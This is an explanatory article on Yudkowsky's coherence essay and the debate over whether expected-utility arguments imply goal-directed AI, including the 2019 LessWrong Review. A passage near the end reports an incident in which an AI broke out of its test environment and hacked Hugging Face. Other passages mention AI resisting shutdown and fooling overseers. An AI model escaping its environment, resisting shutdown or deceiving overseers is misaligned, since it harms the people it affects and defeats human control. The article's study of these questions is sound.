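# Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and its reassessment in the 2019 LessWrong Review

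## What the essay argues

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is an essay defending expected utility, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writes about artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He claims that an agent that never throws away things it wants will behave as if it assigned numbers to outcomes, weighted them by probability and chose the option with the highest total. If he is right, people can predict something about the choices of a very capable machine before anyone has built it.

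Yudkowsky wrote the essay for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. On 12 May 2019, someone cross-posted it with his approval to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, because Arbital had become slow and unreliable. That person told puzzled readers that it was a nontechnical introduction to link to when a conversation about human rationality or advanced AI turns to utility functions. Yudkowsky had already used several of its main examples in a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of that talk. He said there that he cared about the examples because they justify describing advanced future agents by their utility functions, whatever learning method produced those agents.

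The essay opens with a sceptic asking why a machine would use expected utility just because it is academically popular and appears in all the textbooks. Yudkowsky wants a justification that would persuade someone who has no fondness for the mathematics. He starts from a complaint anyone can recognise, that you ended up with less of what you yourself want, and tries to derive the mathematics from avoiding that outcome.

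### Terms and axioms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a fair coin toss that brings utility 4 on heads and 0 on tails has expected utility 2. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is never worse and at least sometimes better, by the agent's own preferences. An agent is coherent, as the term is used here, if its preferences and choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility.

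The best-known route to expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, usually called the VNM theorem. It concerns preferences over gambles. Abram Demski, in a wiki entry for the AI Alignment Forum, lists its four axioms, which in plain words are these:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
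- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences match the expected value of some utility function if they obey four axioms, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theorem takes probabilities as given, and von Neumann and Morgenstern read them as objective chances. Yudkowsky does not mention the theorem. He argues for transitivity and independence but does not address continuity or completeness. Of the two, completeness is more contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*,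 many hold that rationality does not require it, because rationality constrains the judgements people have without obliging them to have a judgement about every pair of options.

Yudkowsky invokes a family of "coherence theorems". Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a companion page, defines these as results showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, or else some penalty follows. The definition is loose, and the page's list includes the VNM theorem, whose statement includes no penalty.

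### Circles, prices and fruit

The opening demonstration concerns transitivity. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because each would have to be larger than the next, and the last larger than the first. Such preferences can also lose the person money. Suppose they are about to receive a mushroom slice. They pay a penny to have pineapple instead, then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free. They now hold the slice they started with and are a penny poorer. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with a version about taxi rides between three Californian cities.

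An agent with any of the six possible strict orderings of the toppings escapes the money pump, so the argument doesn't depend on which topping tastes best. It does assume that the agent's preferences are strong enough that it would pay a penny to act on them, and that it would rather have the penny than not. Yudkowsky states these assumptions in footnotes and adds that the penny can stand for wasted time.

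An ordering of preferences does not yet provide quantities, so Yudkowsky derives them using the example of Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment in 2000. Most subjects in the experiment got angry at Robert for even weighing a child's liver transplant against other uses of the money. In the essay, Robert has $100 million, cares nothing for money itself, and wants to save as many lives as possible. The transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant while turning down ten such dialysis machines, he could save thirty people instead of one with the same $1 million. Once no such reallocation is left, everything he funded costs less per life than everything he refused, and some price per life, say $500,000, separates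 the two groups. This price reflects how else the money could be used to save lives.

The essay notes that the rule about price holds only for options that are small or "granular" enough relative to the budget. An item that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert cannot afford it. Or he may spend his last $4 million on an item that saves eight people because he cannot afford one that saves fifteen for $5 million.

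Robert might also care about more than the number of lives. Perhaps he counts one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds. Then "save the most lives" no longer describes his aim, and Yudkowsky needs an argument that works for several goods at once. He uses an example in which Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than if she hadn't traded at all. She lost them because she valued oranges inconsistently. Her purchase makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her sales only if it is worth no more than 2 or 3.

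The example assumes that Alice wants fruit. A reader of Yudkowsky's repost pointed out that if an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, the value of her holdings goes from −23 to −21 to −18 to −17, so every trade leaves her better off. Yudkowsky does state the assumption, and the argument depends on it, because an observer can't tell whether an agent is wasting resources without already knowing what the agent likes.

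Yudkowsky generalizes from Alice's case that if no set of relative values for the fruits can explain someone's trades, then some other strategy would have left them with more fruit. Taken literally, this is false, as a small example shows. Suppose Alice can choose one of three sealed baskets, which hold 10 apples, 10 oranges, and 4 of each, and she takes the mixed one. Neither of the other baskets dominates it, because each would leave her with none of one fruit. If an apple has a fixed value p and an orange a fixed value q, both positive, the baskets are worth 10p, 10q and 4p + 4q. The larger of 10p and 10q is at least their average, 5p + 5q, which is more than 4p + 4q. So no positive values of p and q make the mixed basket worth the most.

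Alice's choice fits a curved utility function but not a price list. Scoring each basket by the smaller of its two numbers gives 0, 0 and 4, with her choice scoring 4. If Alice values every extra piece, adding the square roots of the two numbers instead gives about 3.2, 3.2 and 4, so her choice still scores highest.

The claim would hold with the granularity caveat, which Yudkowsky attaches to the hospital example but does not repeat for the fruit. If Alice could take half of each single-fruit basket, she would have 5 apples and 5 oranges, and the mixed basket would have fewer of both. With finely divisible options, any undominated bundle maximizes some weighted sum. Even then, the weights describe the trade-off at that bundle and need not carry over to others. For example, someone with twenty apples and one orange may sensibly give up more apples for an orange than someone with ten of each.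 This does not undermine expected utility, which never required constant exchange rates between goods, but the step from "wastes nothing" to "trades at consistent prices" is weaker than the fruit example suggests.

Yudkowsky then expresses all the relative values in an abstract unit, the "utilon". The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by 9.2, or adding a million to each, changes no choice.

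### Why multiply by probabilities

An agent facing uncertainty has to combine the values of outcomes that may or may not happen. Suppose an orange is worth 2 apples and a plum is worth half an apple, and someone offers the agent a coin toss in exchange for one apple. The agent gets an orange if the coin lands heads and three plums if it lands tails. The expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple.

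Yudkowsky would like to derive probabilities rather than assume them. He would first prove that any undominated agent acts as if it multiplied utilities by some set of weights, and then show that the weights obey the rules of probability. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the existence of the weights, and admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. The examples that follow assume the agent multiplies utilities by weights, and address only whether those weights obey the rules of probability.

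An agent might give heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. If it is offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple, it values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It accepts, and so swaps a whole apple for a certain 0.8. An agent whose weights sum to less than 1 makes the opposite mistake. If its weights for all the possibilities add up to 0.9, it values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 and refuses to give one apple for them.

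The same reasoning is traditionally presented as a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Yudkowsky imagines a trader who sets a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and who will buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. If the prices for heads and tails add up to less than $1, a customer can buy both and be certain to profit. If they add up to more than $1, the customer can profit by selling both. Yudkowsky grants that no sensible bookmaker would trade this way, since a customer who can choose which side of the bet to take probably knows something the bookmaker doesn't. He treats the setup as shorthand for a longer story that assumes only a preference for more apples over fewer.

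Yudkowsky's most elaborate case concerns conditional probability. The trader prices three kinds of ticket on two events, Q and R. A ticket on Q costs $0.60. A conditional ticket on R costs $0.70, which is refunded if Q doesn't happen. A joint ticket, which pays only if both events happen, costs $0.20. A customer sells the trader ten Q tickets and ten conditional tickets, and buys ten joint tickets.

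| What happens | Ten Q tickets sold | Ten conditional tickets sold | Ten joint tickets bought | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q fails | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Q happens, R fails | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Q and R both happen | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

The customer profits in every case. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the correct price of the joint ticket as $0.42, the product of the other two prices, and leaves the algebra to the reader. A customer can get the same payoff as a joint ticket by buying 0.7 of a Q ticket for $0.42 and one conditional ticket for $0.70. If Q fails, the $0.70 is refunded. If Q happens, the Q holding pays $0.70, and the conditional ticket pays $1 if R happens too. The customer recovers the price of the conditional ticket either way, so the package has a net cost of $0.42. A trader who sells a joint ticket for $0.20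 is therefore undercharging by $0.22.

### The Allais paradox

These rules for weights would be idle if agents had no reason to multiply by weights in the first place. Yudkowsky's nearest approach to such a reason is a problem due to the French economist Maurice Allais, in slightly adapted form. It has four gambles:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
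- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A over 1B. Asked about the other pair, most choose 2B over 2A. Write a for the utility of $1 million, b for that of $5 million and c for that of nothing. Someone who maximizes expected utility and chooses 1A must have

a > 0.9b + 0.1c.

Halve both sides and add 0.5c to each:

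0.5a + 0.5c > 0.45b + 0.55c.

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B, so this person must also choose 2A. The derivation does not depend on the sizes of a, b and c, so even extreme caution about money cannot explain the common pair of answers. In both pairs, an expected-utility maximizer's choice depends on whether the extra $4 million would improve their life by at least one-ninth as much as the first million did.

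Gambles 2A and 2B are 1A and 1B with the probabilities halved, as if a coin flip first decided whether the player gets to play at all. The common answers, 1A and 2B, violate independence because adding the coin flip changes the preference. Yudkowsky uses a switch to show how this violation loses money. The switch starts at A, and in a minute someone will flip a coin. The player gets nothing on heads, and on tails gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, leaving the switch at A amounts to gamble 2A and moving it to B amounts to 2B, so the player pays a penny to move it. If the coin lands tails, the choice is now between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved the player two pennies on tails and one on heads.

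But the money pump works only on a player who ignores their earlier plan when choosing again after the coin lands. A player who pays one cent to move the switch to B for a 45% chance of $5 million, and then leaves it there, has bought the gamble they wanted. Leaving the switch at A does not dominate this strategy, since B pays more in most of the cases where the coin lands tails. A player who expects to pay to switch back also avoids the loss, by never touching the switch. Both players still have preferences that violate independence, and neither loses two cents. The example therefore does not support Yudkowsky's claim that failing to be viewable as an expected-utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies."

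The essay also gives another argument for independence, which may be more persuasive than the money pump. Once the coin has landed tails, the game that would have followed heads can no longer be played, and it is hard to see why it should affect the choice between the two remaining gambles. But this argument appeals to what seems reasonable, and Yudkowsky had set out to avoid such appeals.

He also answers people who say they simply value certainty. Certainty helps with planning, and expected utility can accommodate that, but a minute's wait is too short for planning. Being sure also feels good, and he concedes that this feeling does not fit the formalism, in which probabilities only multiply utilities and have no utility of their own. He replies that a minute of comfort is a poor reason to give up what another $4 million might do. This is advice about priorities, and someone could reject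 it without following a dominated strategy.

### From the examples to machines

Yudkowsky claims only a limited conclusion from the demonstrations. They do not tell anyone what to value, or whether to count a stranger's happiness equally with one's own, as the separate doctrine of utilitarianism does. Nor do they show that Robert has a price for a life in mind. Even if he finds pricing a life repugnant and only rearranges the budget until he can save no one else, his choices will fit a price. They may fit many prices. If he takes every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000 and has none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

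Yudkowsky writes in the sixth footnote that the demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and that none of them is a proof. He cites Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples of the professional results, and estimates that he knows fewer than 5% of the variants. His case rests on many separate results that seem to point to probabilities and utility functions, and he argues that no rival framework has anything like that support.

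Yudkowsky's interim answer about AI is that, by default and barring special cases, a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look to us at least approximately like an expected-utility maximizer, provided we could not catch it running in circles. He limits the claim to how the machine would look to us because perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real system. Even a very capable machine will therefore make mistakes, but if avoiding a particular circle is too hard for it to compute, humans will not spot the circle either.

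Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the reasoning behind this. An agent that pays to go in circles loses money for nothing, and almost anything that improves a system will tend to remove such losses. The system's programmers may notice the waste, its training may penalize it, or the system may detect and correct it itself. Any inconsistency simple enough for a human to predict should also be easy for the machine to fix.

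The essay lists reasons advanced AI might not become coherent. Some inconsistencies may not harm the agent, so there would be no pressure to remove them. A developer might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be a better decision theory that humans have not found. The essay therefore advises against a safety plan that depends on advanced AI becoming coherent, unless the plan has other safeguards.

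## Whether maximizing expected utility means pursuing goals

Yudkowsky argues that a very capable machine would look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. People who worry about such machines usually picture something more specific, a system that pursues a goal, gathers resources for it and resists being switched off. In December 2018, while Yudkowsky's essay was still only on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that maximizing expected utility does not imply pursuing goals in this sense. Goal-directed behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes across varied circumstances. Shah relies on an intuitive understanding of the term, and some of the later dispute is about what it should mean.

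### A utility function for any behaviour

For any policy, meaning a rule that gives an agent's action after every possible course of events so far, Shah can build a utility function that the policy maximizes. The function assigns utilities to universe-histories, which consist of everything that happens over time, including the agent's own actions. Suppose a robot twitches left or right at each of two steps, so that there are four possible histories. If its policy is to twitch left and then right, the function assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other three. The robot gets a utility of 1, and no other actions would have got it more. If chance plays a part, the function assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, so the policy gets 1 whatever happens by chance.

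Shah's version awards points step by step, 1 for each action that matches the policy. A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out a small flaw. A robot's policy might be to switch itself off at once, but to twitch forever if it is ever still running. Following this policy earns the robot one point, but staying on at the first step loses that point and then earns one for every later step spent twitching, so the policy doesn't maximize the total. Scoring whole histories, as above, avoids the problem.

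Shah gives three examples of behaviour without a goal: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each maximizes the expected value of some utility function built this way. Nobody can exploit them either, since it is hard to find anything they want and could lose. Shah adds that such an agent could in principle be intelligent, since part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting what it does.

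An agent can violate the VNM axioms, but most of them concern gambles. In a world without chance, the only remaining requirement is that the agent's ranking of outcomes be transitive, and an observer who sees one history happen can always meet it by ranking that history above the rest. Shah later accepted that a system's choices could violate the axioms if we also knew how it would choose in other circumstances, with other gambles on offer.

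He also suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a transitive agent's choices among them reduce to one ranked list. Including gambles makes the options infinite, but ten numbers still suffice if the agent obeys the axioms. Whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, and the theorem doesn't restrict that.

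If utility functions can range over universe-histories, coherence alone excludes no behaviour and so cannot imply that AI is a risk. AI may still have goals. Shah "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but he considers this a fact about builders rather than a consequence of the mathematics. He also expects that a system that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function would pursue goals most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. In a later comment, he wrote that people probably will build goal-directed agents.

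### World states and universe-histories

The obvious fix is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Yudkowsky's pizza customer ends up with the same mushroom slice and a penny less, which is a loss only if the customer cares about what they hold at the end and not about the trades along the way. Perhaps coherence does constrain behavior if utility depends only on world states, meaning the state of the world at one moment.

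Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this repair in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He noted that the VNM axioms concern an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single time, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction is about behaviour observed over time. To connect the two, he tried defining coherent behaviour with utility over world states and then with utility over whole histories. He tested both definitions on a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to get back to San Francisco. The behaviour is incoherent under the first definition, because the traveller has spent $150 to end up where they started, but it can be coherent under the second, because the traveller may like round trips.

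However, the first definition rules out ordinary human aims, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. Because records get lost or falsified, there may be no single moment at which the world contains enough information to show whether the aim was achieved. You could add a complete record of the past to the state, but the state would then amount to a history.

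A traveller who makes a round trip does not return to quite the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. An agent can care enormously about such differences without violating any theorem, so even Ngo's first definition of coherence rules out no behaviour unless someone decides which differences count. Ngo concluded that people should stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the general argument.

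In August 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which shows that restricting utility to states can rule out some policies. In his deterministic setting, the current state and the agent's action fix the next state, and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. He proves that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good.

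Wentworth's example is a policy of staying put. Suppose a robot can move between rooms A, B and C and has one move left, but always stays where it is. If it is acting optimally, A must be worth at least as much as B, because the robot could go from A to B and doesn't. For the same reason, B must be worth at least as much as A. The same reasoning applies to C, so all three rooms must be worth the same. A robot that always heads for B, by contrast, is optimal if B is worth 1 and the other rooms 0.

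If twitching leaves Shah's robot where it is, the robot is following the stay-put policy, and the theorem rules out any preference about where it ends up. Shah's construction avoids this only by giving value to the twitches themselves. Wentworth says explicitly that the theorem would be empty if he allowed arbitrary rewards along the way. He thinks coherence is about whether a system maximizes utility over some specific kind of thing, and that it has content mainly when an agent acts now to affect something much later.

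The theorem doesn't require trades or adversaries, and Wentworth expects it to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal. But the test is easy to pass. A robot that moves from room A to room B, from B to A and from C to A is optimal if A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0, though it only avoids room C. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. The proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, and Wentworth does not derive probabilities, which Yudkowsky wanted as well as utilities.

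Ngo's point about the sunburned traveller also applies to Wentworth's theorem. Wentworth finds an inconsistency when an agent could reach the same two states from different starting points and chooses a different state from each. If every route leaves a trace and every trace counts as part of the state, no two routes lead to the same state, so no inconsistency can be found. The theorem therefore constrains behavior only when states are fairly coarse, described by features that someone has already judged important. A commenter on the theorem raised a related worry, asking why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function from the restricted set.

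### Predicting a system by its goals

Ronny Fernandez tried to recover the link to goals without restricting the utility function. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he grants that Shah's logic is sound but thinks it misses a connection. Any system can be modelled as an expected-utility maximizer, but this is a good idea only for some systems. He proposes that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility for some particular utility function and set of beliefs.

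"Best" could mean requiring the least work. To predict a chess program's next move, asking what you would play if you wanted to win is much quicker than working through its code on paper. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world and then picks whichever action scores 1 under Shah's utility function is far longer and predicts no better. Someone who knows only that the robot maximizes "whatever it actually does" cannot predict its next move at all.

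Shah replied that this proves too much. Many non-technical people, including some of his relatives, can best predict a laptop by treating it as if it were pursuing a goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The objection works against the version of the definition that depends on which model is easiest for a particular observer to use. It has less force against the version based on program length, because the relatives' ignorance doesn't affect program length and changing the programming language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount. A commenter also pointed out that a mouse has goals without being dangerous, and suggested that danger grows with how powerful an optimizer the best model describes.

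Even so, the definition leaves open which systems will meet it. Fernandez thought most systems more intelligent than their observer would, but he left the argument for another time. Another commenter doubted the definition would help anyone assess a proposed AI design, because you would have to work out how the system behaves to learn whether it is best modelled as a maximizer, and by then you could check directly whether it deceives people. Shah regarded the proposal as compatible with his own essay, since he wanted arguments about AI risk to be based on goal-directedness rather than utility maximization.

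### Pressure toward coherence

Fernandez and Wentworth describe what a goal-directed system would be like. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives a reason to expect AI systems to become more like that. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, when the useful question is about probability. Coherence might rule out no behaviour and still make some behaviour much more likely.

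She also argues that a program can look coherent from outside and still waste something it values. Suppose an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that only lets you in during the evening. You now pay $1 a week more than you did at first, for classes you can't attend. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if internally it values both your money and the quality of your membership, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting something it values. The program and its makers then have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and more consistent competitors will have an advantage over it.

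Grace guesses that such changes will favour goals. Something that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one elaborate sequence of trades. It will then do much the same things as before with less waste, and so push the world more forcefully in one direction. She does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans coherent, since people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem. It also does not obviously apply to something with no preferences.

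Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for a system that already cares about fairly simple things, but replied that this assumes a goal from the beginning. He was objecting to the step from "intelligent" to "cares about something". He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to questions, would not care about anything, and he doubted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. In the exchange that followed, he and Grace largely agreed that coherence pressure may turn weak goals into strong ones but probably does nothing where there are none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), published two weeks after Grace's essay, accordingly makes the pressure conditional on "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

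Ngo had a different objection. Grace's argument depends on preferences that exist inside a system and are distinct from its behaviour, and he thought nobody had explained what those are. Her own definition, in a footnote, is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they resemble something real, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to have as many of them as possible would go badly wrong. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems showing how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even without a full account of health. Ngo accepted that use, but not the use of utilities to reason about how to design an AI.

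Grace gives an example that partly answers this objection. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but most of us would expect the second to drive off eventually. So hidden conflict can be real and help predict behaviour. But we recognise it in the couple because we already know what it is for a person to want something, and Ngo's complaint is that we lack comparable knowledge about machines.

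### The missing premise

If coherence pressure strengthens goals but doesn't create them, a case for AI risk needs some other reason to expect AI to care about outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) traces several of Yudkowsky's views, including that a superintelligence will behave like a utility maximizer, to an expectation that its preferences will be about future outcomes. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky never says all its preferences will be about outcomes, and might allow for a system that also cares about other things. The commenter was more convinced by the argument that a system with both kinds of preferences will end up caring only about outcomes if it reflects on them.

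The demonstrations in Yudkowsky's essay depend on preferences about outcomes. If Alice enjoyed trading fruit for its own sake, the fun might be worth losing three apples. As another LessWrong commenter observed, the preferences need not concern a single final moment. The arguments still work if an agent cares about many future times, as in Ngo's example of the thousand-year book. They begin to fail when an agent cares more about its immediate actions than about their consequences.

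Yudkowsky replied to Shah's argument in a 2026 comment under the 2018 essay. He thought it missed how his argument works in practice. Developers train AI by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and a score shapes what it does next. Almost any such training that scores later outcomes will penalize a strategy that runs in circles. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. He cited an incident from that year in which an AI broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that a system with arbitrary preferences about histories would have been too incoherent to do that.

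Another commenter responded that this is a good argument and that it fills the gap Shah had identified. We can't infer much from coherence about what a competent agent will do unless we have a reason to think that outcomes matter to the agent. Yudkowsky's reason is based on how developers train AI, and the commenter agreed that they already train it this way. That could stop being true if developers changed their methods.

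The two sides then disagreed about whether an argument that relies on training still counts as a coherence argument. One commenter illustrated the difference with a pretend stock market for bratty high-school students who don't care about the play money but love to see the ticker show 69 or 666. They would pass up obvious profits but lose nothing by their own standards. The reply was that those students would soon run out of money and the consistent traders would dominate. This is Grace's competitive pressure again, which works because the market rewards one particular outcome.

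*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, discusses whether developers could train AI to care about something besides outcomes. Shah's twitching robot is safe but useless, so the essay describes a useful counterpart based on a trading program designed only to make a profit. A second program has a utility of 1 when it copies the first program's legal trades and makes no trade where the first would break the law, and 0 otherwise. This second program is still a utility maximizer, and its preference about its own actions keeps it within the law.

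The author thinks people should argue directly about which systems are easier to train, more attractive to deploy and likely to last once AI does the research. For instance, profit is easier to score than legality because courts work more slowly than markets. A constrained system might take at most roughly two training runs instead of one, since a developer could train an unconstrained system first and then train a second to imitate its acceptable actions. The author concedes that this gets harder as systems approach superintelligence, because the unconstrained system might be dangerous and its overseers might be unable to tell whether an action broke a rule such as "don't fool us".

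## The 2019 LessWrong Review of the essay

Shah questioned what follows if a machine maximizes expected utility. Other readers doubted that Yudkowsky had shown that a rational agent must maximize it. When his Arbital essay appeared on LessWrong in May 2019, a user named Said Achmiz complained in one of the most upvoted comments that it skips two of the four VNM axioms, completeness and continuity, which he and many economists find the most suspect.

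Some readers tried to fill the gap. Adele Lopez suggested that continuity is safe to assume because any agent we build will be computable, and computable functions are continuous. Achmiz replied that an agent whose preferences violate continuity has no utility function, so one could just as well conclude that the agent should do without one. On completeness, another user saw no practical difference between being unwilling to choose between two outcomes and finding them equally acceptable. The two do differ in practice, because adding a dollar to one of two equally good options settles the choice, but it may not settle a choice between options that someone can't compare.

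Achmiz also objected to the fruit example, in which Alice ends up with three fewer apples, an apparent loss. If her preferences are circular, one chain of them may lead from her original fruit to her final fruit and another may lead back, so her preferences don't determine which is worse. He thought that calling the trades stupid then expresses little more than our intuition. He also had doubts about independence, citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that a sensible person might care about how outcomes are spread out and not only about their average utility.

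The moderator who curated the essay on LessWrong called it a key post because the forum had long relied on the argument without anyone making it this explicit. Seeing it spelled out also moved the moderator closer to the critics' position. The moderator thought something was missing, particularly on completeness, and wanted someone to spend serious time on it.

### How the Review worked

Achmiz had asked in 2019 whether there was any point in criticising an essay that might never be revised. The LessWrong Review gave critics another chance to respond. Each year the forum's users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. In his part of *2019 Review*, the announcement of the results, Oliver Habryka writes that the organisers wanted to let everyone know what the community thought of various posts, give authors better long-term feedback and rewards, and produce a book of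 the year's best writing.

Nominations took two weeks and reviews took a month. A commenter on *2019 review voting results* says that a post needed two nominations and a review to reach the ballot. Voting ran from 12 to 26 January 2021. Anyone who had registered before 2019 could vote, but the moderators gave more weight to users with at least 1,000 karma, the points users earn when others upvote them.

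Each voter had 500 points to allocate. The first vote on a post used one point, the second used two more, the third three more, and so on, so four votes required 10 points and thirty required 465. Negative votes used the same number of points. Voters could express a very strong opinion about one post only by giving up most of their influence over the rest.

John Wentworth nominated the Arbital essay somewhat reluctantly, because he didn't enjoy dragging out the old coherence discussions. He called it the canonical reference on the subject but said it had major problems and missing pieces. He wanted people to get to "the right objections, rather than objections based in ignorance". Someone else nominated it only so that the fuller review Wentworth had promised could count. A third commenter was more positive, and had often cited the essay to show that expected utility is a mathematical inevitability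 for anyone who won't accept guaranteed losses. The commenter found this more convincing than pointing at the VNM axioms and saying that they look true. Yudkowsky claims less than this in his own footnote.

Wentworth cited Achmiz's comment as an example of an ignorant objection and complained that Achmiz hadn't even finished the essay. Achmiz himself had said that he only skimmed the part on probability. But that part doesn't discuss completeness or continuity either, so reading it would not have answered his objection.

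### Wentworth's review

Wentworth begins his review by insisting that the essay is not about the VNM theorem, which he thinks is debatably a coherence theorem. He believes that two of the top comments, one of them by Achmiz, mistakenly read the essay as being about VNM. The other comment linked to criticism of the theorem for taking probabilities and preferences as given. Wentworth mainly had in mind Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*.

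Wentworth is referring to the complete class theorem, Savage's theorem and variations on them. Roughly, he says, they show that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some probabilistic model or throws away resources, meaning it could have had more of one resource without having less of another. These theorems derive probabilities rather than assume them. One commenter had doubted this about the complete class theorem, which seemed to them to assume probability from the outset, and had recommended Savage's theorem instead. It is understandable that readers thought of VNM, since Yudkowsky introduces independence as one of a set of axioms often used to describe expected utility.

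The most useful part of the review is Wentworth's discussion of resources. Wentworth accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. Yet Yudkowsky gives several examples of agents that don't maximize utility, so he must be restricting the allowed interpretations somehow. Wentworth suggests that the theorems assume there are resources, such as money, and that the system generally wants more of them. An observer can then infer the system's other preferences from what it spends. If it spends resources to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same state while spending strictly less in every possible world, it has wasted resources and is not an expected-utility maximizer.

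In the pizza example, the resource is pennies. The customer doesn't have to value pennies for their own sake, as long as pennies can buy something the customer wants. Robert, the hospital administrator, likewise doesn't value dollars for their own sake. Wentworth thinks the approach extends well beyond money. For example, he expects the theorems to apply to biological cells, because cells presumably use energy efficiently.

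This also answers Achmiz's question about whether Alice is worse off. We can't tell from her circular preferences, but if apples are a resource, she is worse off by three apples. This answer requires the extra assumption, made before looking at her trades, that apples are a resource.

Wentworth then lists the problems that he thinks critics should have raised.

Financial markets are the standard example of a system that offers no free money, and for idealized markets this can be proved. But even an idealized market is not, in general, equivalent to a single expected-utility maximizer, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. Wentworth calls this "a pretty big red flag". He blames an unstated assumption that the system has no relevant internal state. A market does have internal state, because its next trades depend partly on how wealth is currently distributed among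 its traders.

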